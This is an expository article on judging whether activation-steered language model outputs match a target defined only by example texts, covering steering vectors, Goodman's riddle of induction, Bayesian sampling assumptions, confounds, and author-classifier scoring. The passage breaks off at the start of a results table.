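# Judging whether steered outputs hit a target defined only by examples

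## Steering toward examples and what there is to score

A large language model writes by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Steering changes what the model writes without retraining it, usually by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers have steered models toward a formal tone, toward refusing harmful requests, toward a topic and toward one person's way of writing. Often someone can describe the target in a sentence, and anyone can compare an output with that description. In other cases nobody has described the target, and there are only example texts that have the wanted quality. Those texts set the direction for the steering, and they are also all a checker has for deciding whether it worked.

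Each of these texts is an exemplar, and all the exemplars for one target form an exemplar set. In an invented example, a woman has written twenty short letters, all about her garden, and somebody gives them to a language model with the request "write more like these". The request leaves open whether the new letters should also be about the garden.

### From letters to a steering vector

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token, so changing the activations partway up the stack changes what the model writes.

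Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered a model in about the simplest way possible. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through it, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They then multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the activations while the model continued a different prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

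A single pair of words is thin material, and later methods such as the one in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) average over many examples. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build the vector as a difference of two averages. In a shorter notation than theirs, the recipe is:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{E} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{C}, \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

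Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation vector at the chosen layer, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{E}$ is its average over the exemplar set, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{C}$ is its average over the contrast set, the texts that the exemplars are compared with. The difference $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The right-hand formula applies at the chosen layer while the model generates text.

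Each letter has many tokens and therefore many activation vectors, so the usual first step is to average them into one vector per letter. The next step is to average the twenty letter vectors into one. The same two steps give a vector for the contrast set, and subtracting it from the letters' vector gives $\mathbf{v}$. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation held only two numbers, and that the letters averaged (3, 5) and the contrast texts (1, 5). The steering vector would be (2, 0), because the second numbers are equal and cancel. At a strength of 0.5, the program would add (1, 0) to the activations as the model writes.

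That cancelling matters a lot in practice. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) set out to steer toward behaviours that are "not well-defined" but that a dataset can capture, as with the garden letters. They pointed out that all of a model's activations share a large common offset, whatever the text is about. When they averaged activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories without subtracting anything, the three vectors had the same closest words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Once they subtracted the average over a general sample of text, the fantasy vector was close to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector was close to "victorious".

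Later work chooses the contrast set more carefully. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, wanted a model to write scientific abstracts in one author's style, given three of that author's abstracts. They had the model write its own neutral abstract of each of the three papers and subtracted those, because subtracting other authors' abstracts, which cover other topics, would have left the author's subject matter in the vector. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) does the same for ordinary users, contrasting each user's past responses with a general model's responses to the same inputs. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, have a model rewrite the exemplar to reverse one aspect at a time, such as its tone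 or structure, and merge the resulting vectors.

For the garden letters, the neutral-version method would mean reducing each letter to a few points, having the model write a plain letter from those points, and subtracting the twenty plain letters from hers. Popp and colleagues concede that their version needs an outline of every exemplar's paper in addition to the exemplars.

Finished texts also may not be a good source of activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested three models and changed only the text that supplied the activations. Their targets included mentioning coffee, writing with many emoji, and refusing to answer. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average when they read the last token of a prompt that stated the target and had no answer yet. It succeeded about 20% of the time when they read only answers that displayed the target.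 None of their targets was an individual's style, so those rates may not carry over. But a bundle of letters contains only answers, and the better source depended on a written instruction, which is missing when only examples define the target. A vector made from examples may therefore be weak, and the only way to find out is to score the steered outputs.

The strength $\alpha$ must also be chosen. If it is too small, steering has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that most tokens become more probable and then less probable as the strength rises. Unrelated tokens reach their peak probability before tokens related to the target. This leaves a band of strengths where the writing has moved toward the target but has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The position of the peak varies between prompts.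 Popp and colleagues tried a range of values on validation data and settled on 0.875, while Tran and colleagues search for a new value for every input. Any such search needs a number to maximise, so some kind of score is already in use before the evaluation itself begins.

### A description or a set of examples

Many steering experiments state their target in words. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, starts from lists of short descriptions. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reuses one of those lists and gives this sample: "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". The targets in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) include a consistently formal tone and a response with exactly three bullet points. Such a description also serves as a scoring rubric, which a second language model uses to judge how well the output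 matches the target. The AxBench judge also scores fluency and whether the response follows the instruction.

Experiments of this kind also use examples, which can blur the difference. AxBench supplies 144 examples per concept for building steering vectors, half with the concept and half without. But a language model wrote the positive ones to fit the concept's description, so anyone who doubts an example can check it against that description. The garden letters have no such description, so two readers who disagree about whether a new letter is like hers can only consult the twenty letters.

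*PersonalBench* (2026) uses a judge model for both kinds of marking, in separate calls. In one, the judge gets a generated text and answers five yes-or-no questions about style traits, without seeing any text by the real author. In the other, it gets the generated text and a text by the real author, with no list of traits, and decides whether the same person could plausibly have written both. Commercial products offer the same choice when users specify a style. Anthropic's *Configuring and using styles*, a help page for the chatbot Claude, tells users they can upload writing samples or describe the style they want.

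People most often choose samples when they want to capture a personal voice. Few people could describe their own prose, but nearly everyone has sent mail that shows it. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) promises email drafts in the user's "natural voice", and *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) sums up the task as "write like me". Samples can also help capture a house tone, since an organisation may have years of newsletters that sound alike but a style guide that covers little beyond punctuation. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*, which announced styles built from a user's own samples, mentions a marketer working on brand guidelines among the expected users.

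People also recognise qualities that they have no name for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words for concepts that would otherwise take a paragraph or a whole book to explain each time. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and defining it only through example answers. One of their targets, answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, had little to do with style in the usual sense. A computer can measure this property, but it would be hard to tell a writer how to produce it.

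Even a detailed description of a user's style can work less well than examples of it. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a profile with 28 headings from four of a user's texts. The profile covered such things as sentence length, hedging, punctuation and ways of closing, with quotations as evidence. They then compared writing generated from the profile alone with writing generated from the four texts. Across three models, three writing tasks and three measures of word overlap with what the user really wrote, the profile alone did worse in all 27 comparisons.

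This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shared subject matter raises word overlap and the four texts supply plenty of it. When a judge model scored style, the profile alone came out ahead in five of the nine settings and behind in three. Within those scores, writing from the profile did worse on vocabulary in all nine settings and better on formatting in six, so a written description seems to preserve layout but lose vocabulary.

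Hewitt and colleagues' experiment points the same way, though unevenly. They taught a model a new word from examples, asked it to explain the word, and then put the explanation into the prompt in the word's place. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the example answers each version closed. Averaged over seven targets, the new word closed 92% of the gap and the explanation 83%. For answers that overuse the word "like", the new word closed 103% and the explanation 32%. For deliberately wrong answers, the explanation did better than the new word. So a description captures some example-defined targets quite well but misses much of others, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen with a new set of examples.

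Most of the measured cases concern writing style, because authorship gives evaluators a factual label to score against when the target has no description. Jangra and colleagues chose their eight datasets, which include Enron emails, news reports, song lyrics and blog posts, partly because each holds several texts by the same author. Popp and colleagues collected 1,232 papers by 203 authors and took none from after 2022, so that no modern language model could have written the abstracts they treated as genuine. A house tone has no such label, since many people write in it and some of them write it badly. Authorship is also only a proxy for the target, because the person who asked for "more like these" may care about something narrower or broader than who wrote the text.

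### Three qualities and four kinds of scorer

A steered letter can fail on three separate qualities. Target fidelity is how close the output comes to the target that the exemplars represent. Coherence is whether the output is fluent, sensible text. Content preservation is whether the output still says what the source or the request required. "Write more like these" requires almost no specific content, so for the garden letters, content preservation matters only when the request adds something, such as thanking a neighbour for lending a ladder.

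These three come from older research on rewriting sentences in another style. Jangra and colleagues drop coherence for their purposes because current models nearly always write fluently, and they leave content preservation to other studies. That is reasonable for models instructed through the prompt but less safe for steering, where a large enough $\alpha$ can ruin any model's text. The judge in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* has an over-steering grade for this, which covers both gibberish and answers that are full of the requested emoji but ignore the question. Scoring the two failures separately would show which one had happened.

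Tran and colleagues' results show how misleading target fidelity can be when read alone. Their task was to rewrite a source text in the style of an exemplar without changing its meaning. On Reddit posts, with the smaller of their two models, showing the model the exemplar and asking it to imitate the style gave a style similarity of 0.85, against 0.66 for their steering method. But the prompted model had largely copied the exemplar. Its outputs' overlap in wording with the exemplar was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.04 for steering, and their similarity in meaning to the source was 0.29, against 0.68. In the garden case, a machine that returned the correspondent's own letters with a few words changed would also score high on fidelity.

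A scorer is whatever is used to evaluate an output. Four kinds are in use, and all of them mainly measure target fidelity. A classifier trained on the exemplars and on contrasting texts computes how likely a new text is to belong with the exemplars. A judge model is a language model that is given some exemplars and the output, then asked a question about them, such as whether one person could have written both. In a human discrimination test, readers try to tell steered texts from genuine ones, and the steering does well when they do no better than guessing. A set-level metric computes the distance between the full set of outputs and the full set of exemplars.

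## What a finite set of examples leaves undecided

Any scorer must judge a letter that is not one of the twenty. The twenty letters alone do not determine that judgment, and the argument for this needs three premises.

Here, a concept is any rule that sorts texts into those that belong and those that do not. Many concepts contain all twenty letters. "Letters in her voice" does, but so does "short letters", because all twenty happen to be short. So do "letters about a garden" and, if she wrote them all in the 1970s, "letters of the 1970s". Any two of these concepts disagree about some text, and since they agree about the twenty, that text must be outside the set. Steering also produces texts outside the set, unless the model merely copies. The examples alone therefore do not determine which outputs are hits. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several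 hypotheses that conflict about unseen cases.

Someone could resist by saying that the concepts might disagree only about texts that no model would ever write. That is not so for these four readings, because three quite ordinary outputs separate them:

| Invented output | Her voice | Short letters | Garden letters | Letters of the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief note on pruning roses, in the model's usual prose, that mentions a website | miss | hit | hit | miss |
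| Four pages in her voice about a train journey in 1974 | hit | miss | miss | hit |
| A brief note in her voice about a grandson's smartphone | hit | hit | miss | miss |

Many more than four readings fit the examples. Suppose that steering produces ten new letters. A concept that contains the original twenty can include or exclude each new one, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to sort them. Any given new letter is a hit under exactly 512 of these. If every way of sorting counts equally, each new letter has a 50% chance of being a hit, and a thousand more examples would not change that.

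### Goodman's emeralds

Most of those 1,024 sortings are silly, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which ones to exclude. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, he supposes that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. He then defines "grue", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is grue as well as green, so the same observations seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be blue.

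The same trick works on letters. Consider a concept that contains every text written in her voice before today and every text written in the style of a tax demand from today onward. All twenty letters fit this concept, but a perfect imitation of her written tomorrow would not.

Goodman argued that the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it, because whether a definition needs one depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, so "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes it, is entrenchment. People have made far more predictions with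 "green" than with "grue", so the hypothesis that uses "green" overrides the one that uses "grue".

Entrenchment rules out the tax demand but does not help with the garden, because "about a garden" and "in her voice" are both established ways of describing a letter. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither overrides the other, as here, Goodman counts both as nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence does not justify extending either to new cases.

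Another of his examples is closer to the case of the letters. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to expect that other pieces do too, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives us no reason to expect that the other men there are. Likewise, the garden could be something to expect in her other letters, or it could just happen to appear in these twenty. Anyone who knew her would know whether she ever wrote about anything else, but we can't tell from the twenty letters.

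### Three letters and a factor of a thousand

People learn concepts from a handful of examples, so they must have some way of choosing among the concepts that fit. Bayesian accounts of learning describe this choice with two quantities. The prior, $P(h)$, is how plausible a concept $h$ is before anyone sees the examples. The likelihood, $P(X \mid h)$, is how probable the examples $X$ would be if $h$ were the right concept. Multiplying the two gives the plausibility of $h$ after the examples, relative to other concepts.

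The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed that a learner may treat the examples as random draws from the concept itself. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call this assumption strong sampling. If a concept contains $s$ texts, each has a chance of $1/s$ of coming up in a draw, so for $n$ independent draws:

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{n}$$

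This holds when $h$ contains all the examples. If it leaves out even one, the likelihood is zero. When two concepts both contain all the examples, the formula gives the smaller one a higher likelihood, which is called the size principle.

Suppose there are 1,000 letters in her voice, 100 of them about the garden, and an evaluator sees three letters, all about the garden. Under the narrow reading, "garden letters in her voice", the likelihood is (1/100)³, or one in a million. Under the broad reading, "letters in her voice", it is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. The three letters are 1,000 times more likely under the narrow reading, because three garden letters in a row would be a strange coincidence if the target were all letters in her voice.

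The prior then adjusts those odds. An evaluator who initially favored the broad reading 50 to 1 would end up favoring the narrow one 20 to 1. With all twenty letters the factor is 10^20, which would outweigh any reasonable prior. The effect is weaker when the two concepts are closer in size. If half of her letters were about the garden, each example would only double the odds, and ten would bring them to about 1,000 to 1.

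The same arithmetic applies to features that nobody had in mind. Suppose all twenty letters are between 150 and 250 words long. If every length within a range is equally likely, the letters are 2^20, or about a million, times more probable under that range than under a range of 100 to 300 words, which is twice as wide. But perhaps she kept her letters short because she only had small notepaper. The inference would then be right about her letters but of no use to someone who wants longer ones.

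The smallest concept that contains the twenty letters is just those twenty letters. Its size is 20, so the formula favors it over the 100 garden letters by 5^20, or about 95 trillion to 1. Under this reading, only a copy of an exemplar is a hit. That is implausible, because a person who already has the letters would hardly ask for them again. But this reason comes from the request rather than from the examples, so in Bayesian terms it belongs in the prior.

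### Who picked the letters

That calculation assumes strong sampling, in which examples are drawn at random from the target. Suppose instead that her niece took twenty letters from a folder of her aunt's correspondence with a gardening club. The niece wants her aunt's voice, but the letters would be about gardening whatever she wanted, because of the folder they came from. In weak sampling like this, the examples are chosen independently of the target, and we know only that they belong to it. Every concept that contains them then has the same likelihood. The factor of 1,000 to 1 becomes 1 to 1 however many letters she takes out, so only the prior can favor one reading over another.

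Most real exemplar sets probably fall between fully independent draws and draws that add no new information. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters and a Tooheys New, all at 4.6% alcohol, and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. Four independent draws like these would be strong evidence that all beer has between 4% and 5% alcohol. But two of them are the same beer, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same bars. Perhaps only one or two count as independent draws, so the learner should not be astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

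Their model therefore includes a number θ, the probability that any given example is a genuine draw from the concept. As a first approximation, they suggest counting $n$ examples as only θ$n$. Letters from one woman to one club over a few summers are correlated much as the beers are. If θ were 0.15, the twenty letters would count as three, and the odds for the garden reading would drop from 10^20 to 1 to the original 1,000 to 1.

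People do not agree on θ. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most participants generalised as though they believed in a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture varied a lot from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, though not consistently even then. So two readers with the same twenty letters can both reason well and still disagree about a steered letter. An evaluator who tells readers how the letters were chosen removes one source of that disagreement.

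### What contrast texts and varied exemplars rule out

A contrast text works as a negative example, ruling out every concept that includes it. Suppose the niece's contrast set is short letters about gardens that her aunt's neighbours wrote in the 1970s. These rule out "short letters", "garden letters" and "letters of the 1970s", which leaves only "her voice" of the four readings. A contrast set of long business reports from last year would rule out none of the four.

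Choosing a contrast set therefore partly decides what the target is, and people can make that decision without noticing. The neutral rewrites that Popp and colleagues use cancel the topic. But if the model rewrote the letters this way, its versions would be modern and machine-written as well as neutral, so subtracting them would leave her decade and anything that merely marks the letters as a person's work, along with her voice.

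Tran and colleagues control more tightly, because the aspects they reverse come from a fixed list: tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. They took the list from literary criticism and composition teaching. It is in effect a general description of style, so their method depends on a verbal description even though it starts from an exemplar. That seems acceptable as long as the list covers what the user cares about.

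Varying the exemplars has a similar effect. One letter about a train journey rules out the garden reading, since a concept that leaves out an exemplar has a likelihood of zero. One long letter rules out "short letters", and one from 1995 rules out the decade as a requirement. Three well-chosen letters narrow down the target more than a thousand further garden letters would, but somebody has to think of a feature in order to vary it. Setting aside five of the garden letters for testing would not expose the problem, because they are about the garden too.

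### What gets into the vector

Eliminating concepts is a matter of logic, but building a steering vector is a matter of averaging. If nineteen letters are about the garden and one is about a train, the garden reading is dead as a hypothesis, yet the average still carries 95% of the garden. A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that the activation vector of letter $i$, after subtracting the contrast average, is the sum of the target $\mathbf{t}$, a confound $\mathbf{c}$ that every letter shares, and some remainder $\mathbf{e}_i$ peculiar to that letter. The steering vector is then:

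$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}_i$$

If the remainders are independent and average to zero, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With twenty letters, it is about 4.5 times smaller than with one. The confound stays the same size no matter how many letters there are.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much an uneven mix of topics in the examples can harm steering vectors. They sorted examples of ten AxBench concepts into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They then built ordinary vectors by subtracting the average over all the concepts from each concept's average. With the skewed data, the vectors' AxBench score fell by 46%, from 0.565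 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. The cosine similarity between vector and topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the vectors had mostly become topic vectors.

When the researchers used the topic labels to remove the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, compares the target with the other concepts and discards directions in which the others vary more than the target does. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. This helps anyone who has many labelled concepts to compare, but not someone with only one bundle of letters. A feature that only the target's exemplars had could also pass through the filter as part of the target. The drop was easy to see because AxBench concepts have written descriptions. With the letters, a vector that mostly encoded "garden" would produce plausible garden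 letters, and there would be no description to check them against.

Earlier evidence is harder to interpret. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two models at several strengths on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's opinions and personality. They measured how fast the preference for the wanted option rose with steering strength. On several datasets, stronger steering reduced that preference for almost half of the questions. They suspected that the vectors had picked up surface features, such as whether the wanted option was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". On some datasets, these features explained much of the variation between questions.

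But Tan and colleagues had randomised the options, so "A" was the wanted answer about as often as "B", and an unbalanced dataset cannot be the cause. They concluded that models are easier to steer toward some options than others, and that balancing the data does not fix this. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Their result is a reason to check steered outputs one prompt at a time, since a positive average can hide many prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. It is weaker evidence about confounds than the skewed-topic experiment, in which the researchers deliberately introduced the confound.

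Confounds can also come from the way people sort examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by subtracting the cases a model gets wrong from those it gets right, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all the errors are on contradictions, the vector mostly captures the difference between the two answer labels. Adding it then makes the model prefer one label, which can look like better reasoning. Sorting letters into good and bad imitations carries a similar risk if the bad ones all happen to be long.

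Low agreement among the examples is a useful warning sign. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of example pairs and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. High agreement is ambiguous, because it can come from features other than the target. Twenty letters about a garden, for example, will agree partly because they share a subject.

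A vector's ability to separate the exemplars from other texts is weak evidence that steering with it will produce the target. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, yet suppress the concept when used for steering. The outputs themselves therefore need scoring.

### Vectors from a single exemplar

With one letter, the formula above keeps all of $\mathbf{e}_1$, including incidental details such as the weather that week and the cousin who was visiting. The size principle also helps little, because one garden letter favours the narrow reading by only 10 to 1. Some methods nonetheless use very few examples. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector, for instance, was built from a single pair of prompts.

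The evidence suggests that a single example can produce an effect but tends to need help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples used to build each vector and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. Vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose, and the text collapsed only at higher strengths. As the sets grew, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank, but steering improved. This is what we would expect from the formula, since part of the length of a vector built from few examples comes from the peculiarities of those examples.

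Instead of averaging, one can adjust a vector until the model gives the wanted text a higher probability and the unwanted text a lower one. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) does this with one training example, to stop models that describe pictures from inventing details. Because a single example might not lead to a good vector, the method adds a term that pulls the vector toward an anchor, which comes from comparing the original picture with one reconstructed from the model's own caption. Steering worked substantially better with the anchor, so some of the success came from information that the training example did not supply.

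A set of examples can constrain the choice of steering vector only loosely. In one test in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), training on the same task five times from different random starting points gave vectors with low similarity to one another. Popp and colleagues also found two nearly perpendicular vectors that scored about equally well on style. Such vectors may behave alike on the tested prompts but differently on others.

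### Whether the exemplars simply are the target

One could reject the whole problem by arguing that the niece is stipulating what she means when she says "more like these", and that a stipulation cannot be false. On this view the letters themselves are the target, so there is no hidden target for them to leave undecided.

Taken literally, that means only copies of the twenty texts hit the target. If the target is instead whatever resembles the twenty, someone has to specify in what respect. The objector can stipulate that too, for example by counting a text as a hit if it lies within a set distance of the letters in a style embedding. A style embedding is a vector computed from a text so that texts by the same author get nearby vectors. Every output is then either a hit or a miss. But the embedding and the distance now define much of the target, and a different embedding would define a different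 target from the same letters.

The more serious difficulty is that the niece will go on rejecting outputs. If a steered letter passes the stipulated test and she says her aunt would never have written it, she is treating the test as mistaken, which she could hardly do if the test were all she meant. Goodman described definitions similarly. A definition of "tree" has to apply to what people call trees and exclude what they refuse to call trees, and people drop it if it fails to do either. Once it passes, it can decide cases that usage had left open.

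The adjustment can also go the other way. Goodman notes that people sometimes let a definition overrule ordinary usage, as when they accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. The niece might read a steered letter about a train journey and realise that she would like more of those. Each of her verdicts may then be a fresh stipulation that reveals nothing about what she wanted before, but an evaluator does not have to settle this. Either way, her verdicts provide information that the twenty letters lacked, and a score that conflicts with them does not measure what she wants.

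She can give those verdicts without being able to define the target. Similarly, Goodman admitted in a 1947 letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he could not define which predicates support predictions, though he could usually recognize one, and wrote, "I understand the term in extension."

An evaluator can use that ability with few questions by asking her about outputs on which the readings disagree. If the target is one of the four readings in the table, the pruning note and the smartphone note are enough to identify it. If she accepts only the smartphone note, the target is her aunt's voice; if only the pruning note, garden letters; if both, short letters; and if neither, letters of the 1970s. Combined readings need more questions. "Short letters in her aunt's voice" gives the same two answers as "her aunt's voice", and only the four pages about the train journey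 separate them. Where there is nobody to ask, the evaluator has to choose a reading and state it next to the score.

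## Classifiers trained on the examples

Training a classifier on the examples is one way to settle what target they define without asking anyone. Suppose a niece wants a model steered to write letters like her aunt's. She collects her aunt's letters and letters by other people, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Steered letters that it classifies as the aunt's count as hits. However, the classifier may rely on any feature that separates the two sets, whether or not the niece cares about it.

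### Picking an author from a fixed list

The simplest design picks one name from a fixed list. The classifier receives texts labelled with their authors, and training adjusts its weights until it picks the right name as often as possible. For a new text $x$, it computes a number $z_k$ for every author $k$ on the list and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

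The probability depends only on the differences between the numbers. Suppose the list holds the aunt and three neighbours. An excellent imitation of the aunt might get 4 for her and 2 for each neighbour, which gives her a probability of 71%. A letter in flat chatbot prose that resembles none of the four might get −4 for her and −6 for each neighbour, which also gives 71%. The niece can learn from the probability whether a letter is more like her aunt's than like the neighbours', but she also wants to know how closely it resembles her aunt's. Adding another person to the list requires retraining the classifier.

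Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained a classifier like this on sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. It named the right novelist for 87% of genuine test sentences. They used it to score 50,000 sentences from models fine-tuned to write like the five. Among verdicts with more than 93% confidence, the classifier named the right novelist for 93% of the genuine sentences and the intended novelist for 82% of the sentences from their better model.

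They also measured which words most influenced the verdicts. For Melville these included "whale" and "Captain", and for Austen they included "Bennet" and "Knightley". A sentence that mentions a whale is therefore more likely to be classified as Melville, whatever its style. Rezaei and colleagues concede that the names may obscure deeper features such as syntax and rhythm. Much of the 87% may come from matching characters' names to novels.

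A classifier can score much lower on machine-written texts than on genuine ones. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) trained a classifier on passages by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, using counts of strings three to five characters long. It identified the author of 96.6% of held-out genuine passages, where guessing would get a third. Three language models rewrote 96 short accounts of a Paris bus journey in each author's style, and the classifier matched 66.4% of the rewrites to the intended author.

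The gap has at least three possible causes. The imitations may be poor, or the classifier may handle machine prose badly. The classifier may also have learned each book's people and places, which don't appear in an account of a bus journey. The second number is weak evidence because it can change greatly with the classifier's features. When counts of common words such as articles and pronouns replaced character strings, Gemini's imitations of Céline dropped from a tie for first place among the three models, at 81%, to last place, at 28%. Both classifiers did well on genuine passages (the common-word version scored 82.8%), so accuracy on genuine text doesn't show which ranking of the imitators is right.

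### Asking whether two texts share an author

Same-author verification doesn't need a list of authors. The scorer takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that one person wrote both, and a threshold turns that estimate into yes or no. It is trained on pairs of texts, some by one author and some by two. It can then judge letters steered toward a new person without retraining, because the evaluator only has to pair each steered letter with a genuine one.

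*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) shows how to set the threshold, using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. An existing model, LUAR, computed a style embedding for each review, and the distance between two reviews was one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. A cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. No reviewer in the collection wrote twice about the same product category, so a shared subject cannot explain much of this difference.

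They then gave six language models three reviews by each of 100 reviewers and asked for a review of another kind of product in the same style. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.5% of its reviews under the threshold, Claude Opus 4.5 got 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast got 1.5%, and the other three models got none. These models have since had successors, but Gemini's result shows how copying can improve a style score. Under the simpler of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the examples. The same comparison among the reviewers' own reviews found 58. A prompt that told the model not to copy only reduced the count to 690. The copied sentences inevitably scored well on the embedding, since they really were in the reviewer's style.

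A pass rate therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how much wording the outputs copy from the examples. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) computes word overlap with the author's training texts and treats high overlap as a warning of memorised text.

Gupta and Ishihara kept only people whose reviews all lay within the threshold of one another, so these people's genuine reviews were almost guaranteed to pass. Most people are less consistent. Among the 100 people kept, the more consistent reviewers were easier for five of the six models to imitate, while an unusual style made no reliable difference.

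### Looking up the nearest exemplars

Nearest-neighbour lookup also picks from a list of names, but adding a name takes no training. Popp and colleagues, whose steering vectors for authors of scientific abstracts came up earlier, built their scorer this way. They fine-tuned a small language model to name an abstract's author, then removed its last layer, which held the fixed list of names, and kept the layers that turn a text into a vector. They stored the vector of each genuine abstract with its author's name. To score a new abstract, the program finds the three closest stored vectors and outputs the author who accounts for at least two of them. If all three have different authors, it outputs the author of the closest one.

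Storing a few of a new author's texts adds her to the lookup. The niece could store fifteen of the letters and hold back five to test whether the lookup attributes them to the right author. Five is a very small test set, though, since each letter changes the accuracy by 20 points.

Popp and colleagues tested the lookup on one unseen paper by each of 203 authors. It named the right author for 53.2% of the genuine abstracts, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but it missed nearly half.

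They then had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write an abstract for each of the same papers from a bullet-point outline, with no information about the author. The lookup identified the right author for 31.0% of these abstracts, and nearly all of that accuracy must come from the outlines, chiefly from their subject matter. For example, an author who always writes about one kind of algorithm is easy to identify by topic.

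### Floor and ceiling

These two numbers are the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the score of unsteered output written for the same requests, and the ceiling is the score of genuine held-out exemplars. A perfect imitation should score about 53% on this test, and a model that ignores the author altogether scores 31%. Someone who compared a steered score of 34.5% with the 0.5% for guessing would call it a triumph, although the unsteered model had already covered most of that distance. It is more useful to ask how much of the gap the steering closes:

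$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Popp and colleagues compared six ways of writing the abstracts. The table gives their accuracies and the counts and shares calculated from them. The quality column shows how often a judge model preferred the generated abstract to the author's own abstract for the same paper.

| Method | Style accuracy | Correct of 203 | Share of gap closed | Won on quality | Accuracy, 328 new authors |
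|---|---|---|---|---|---|
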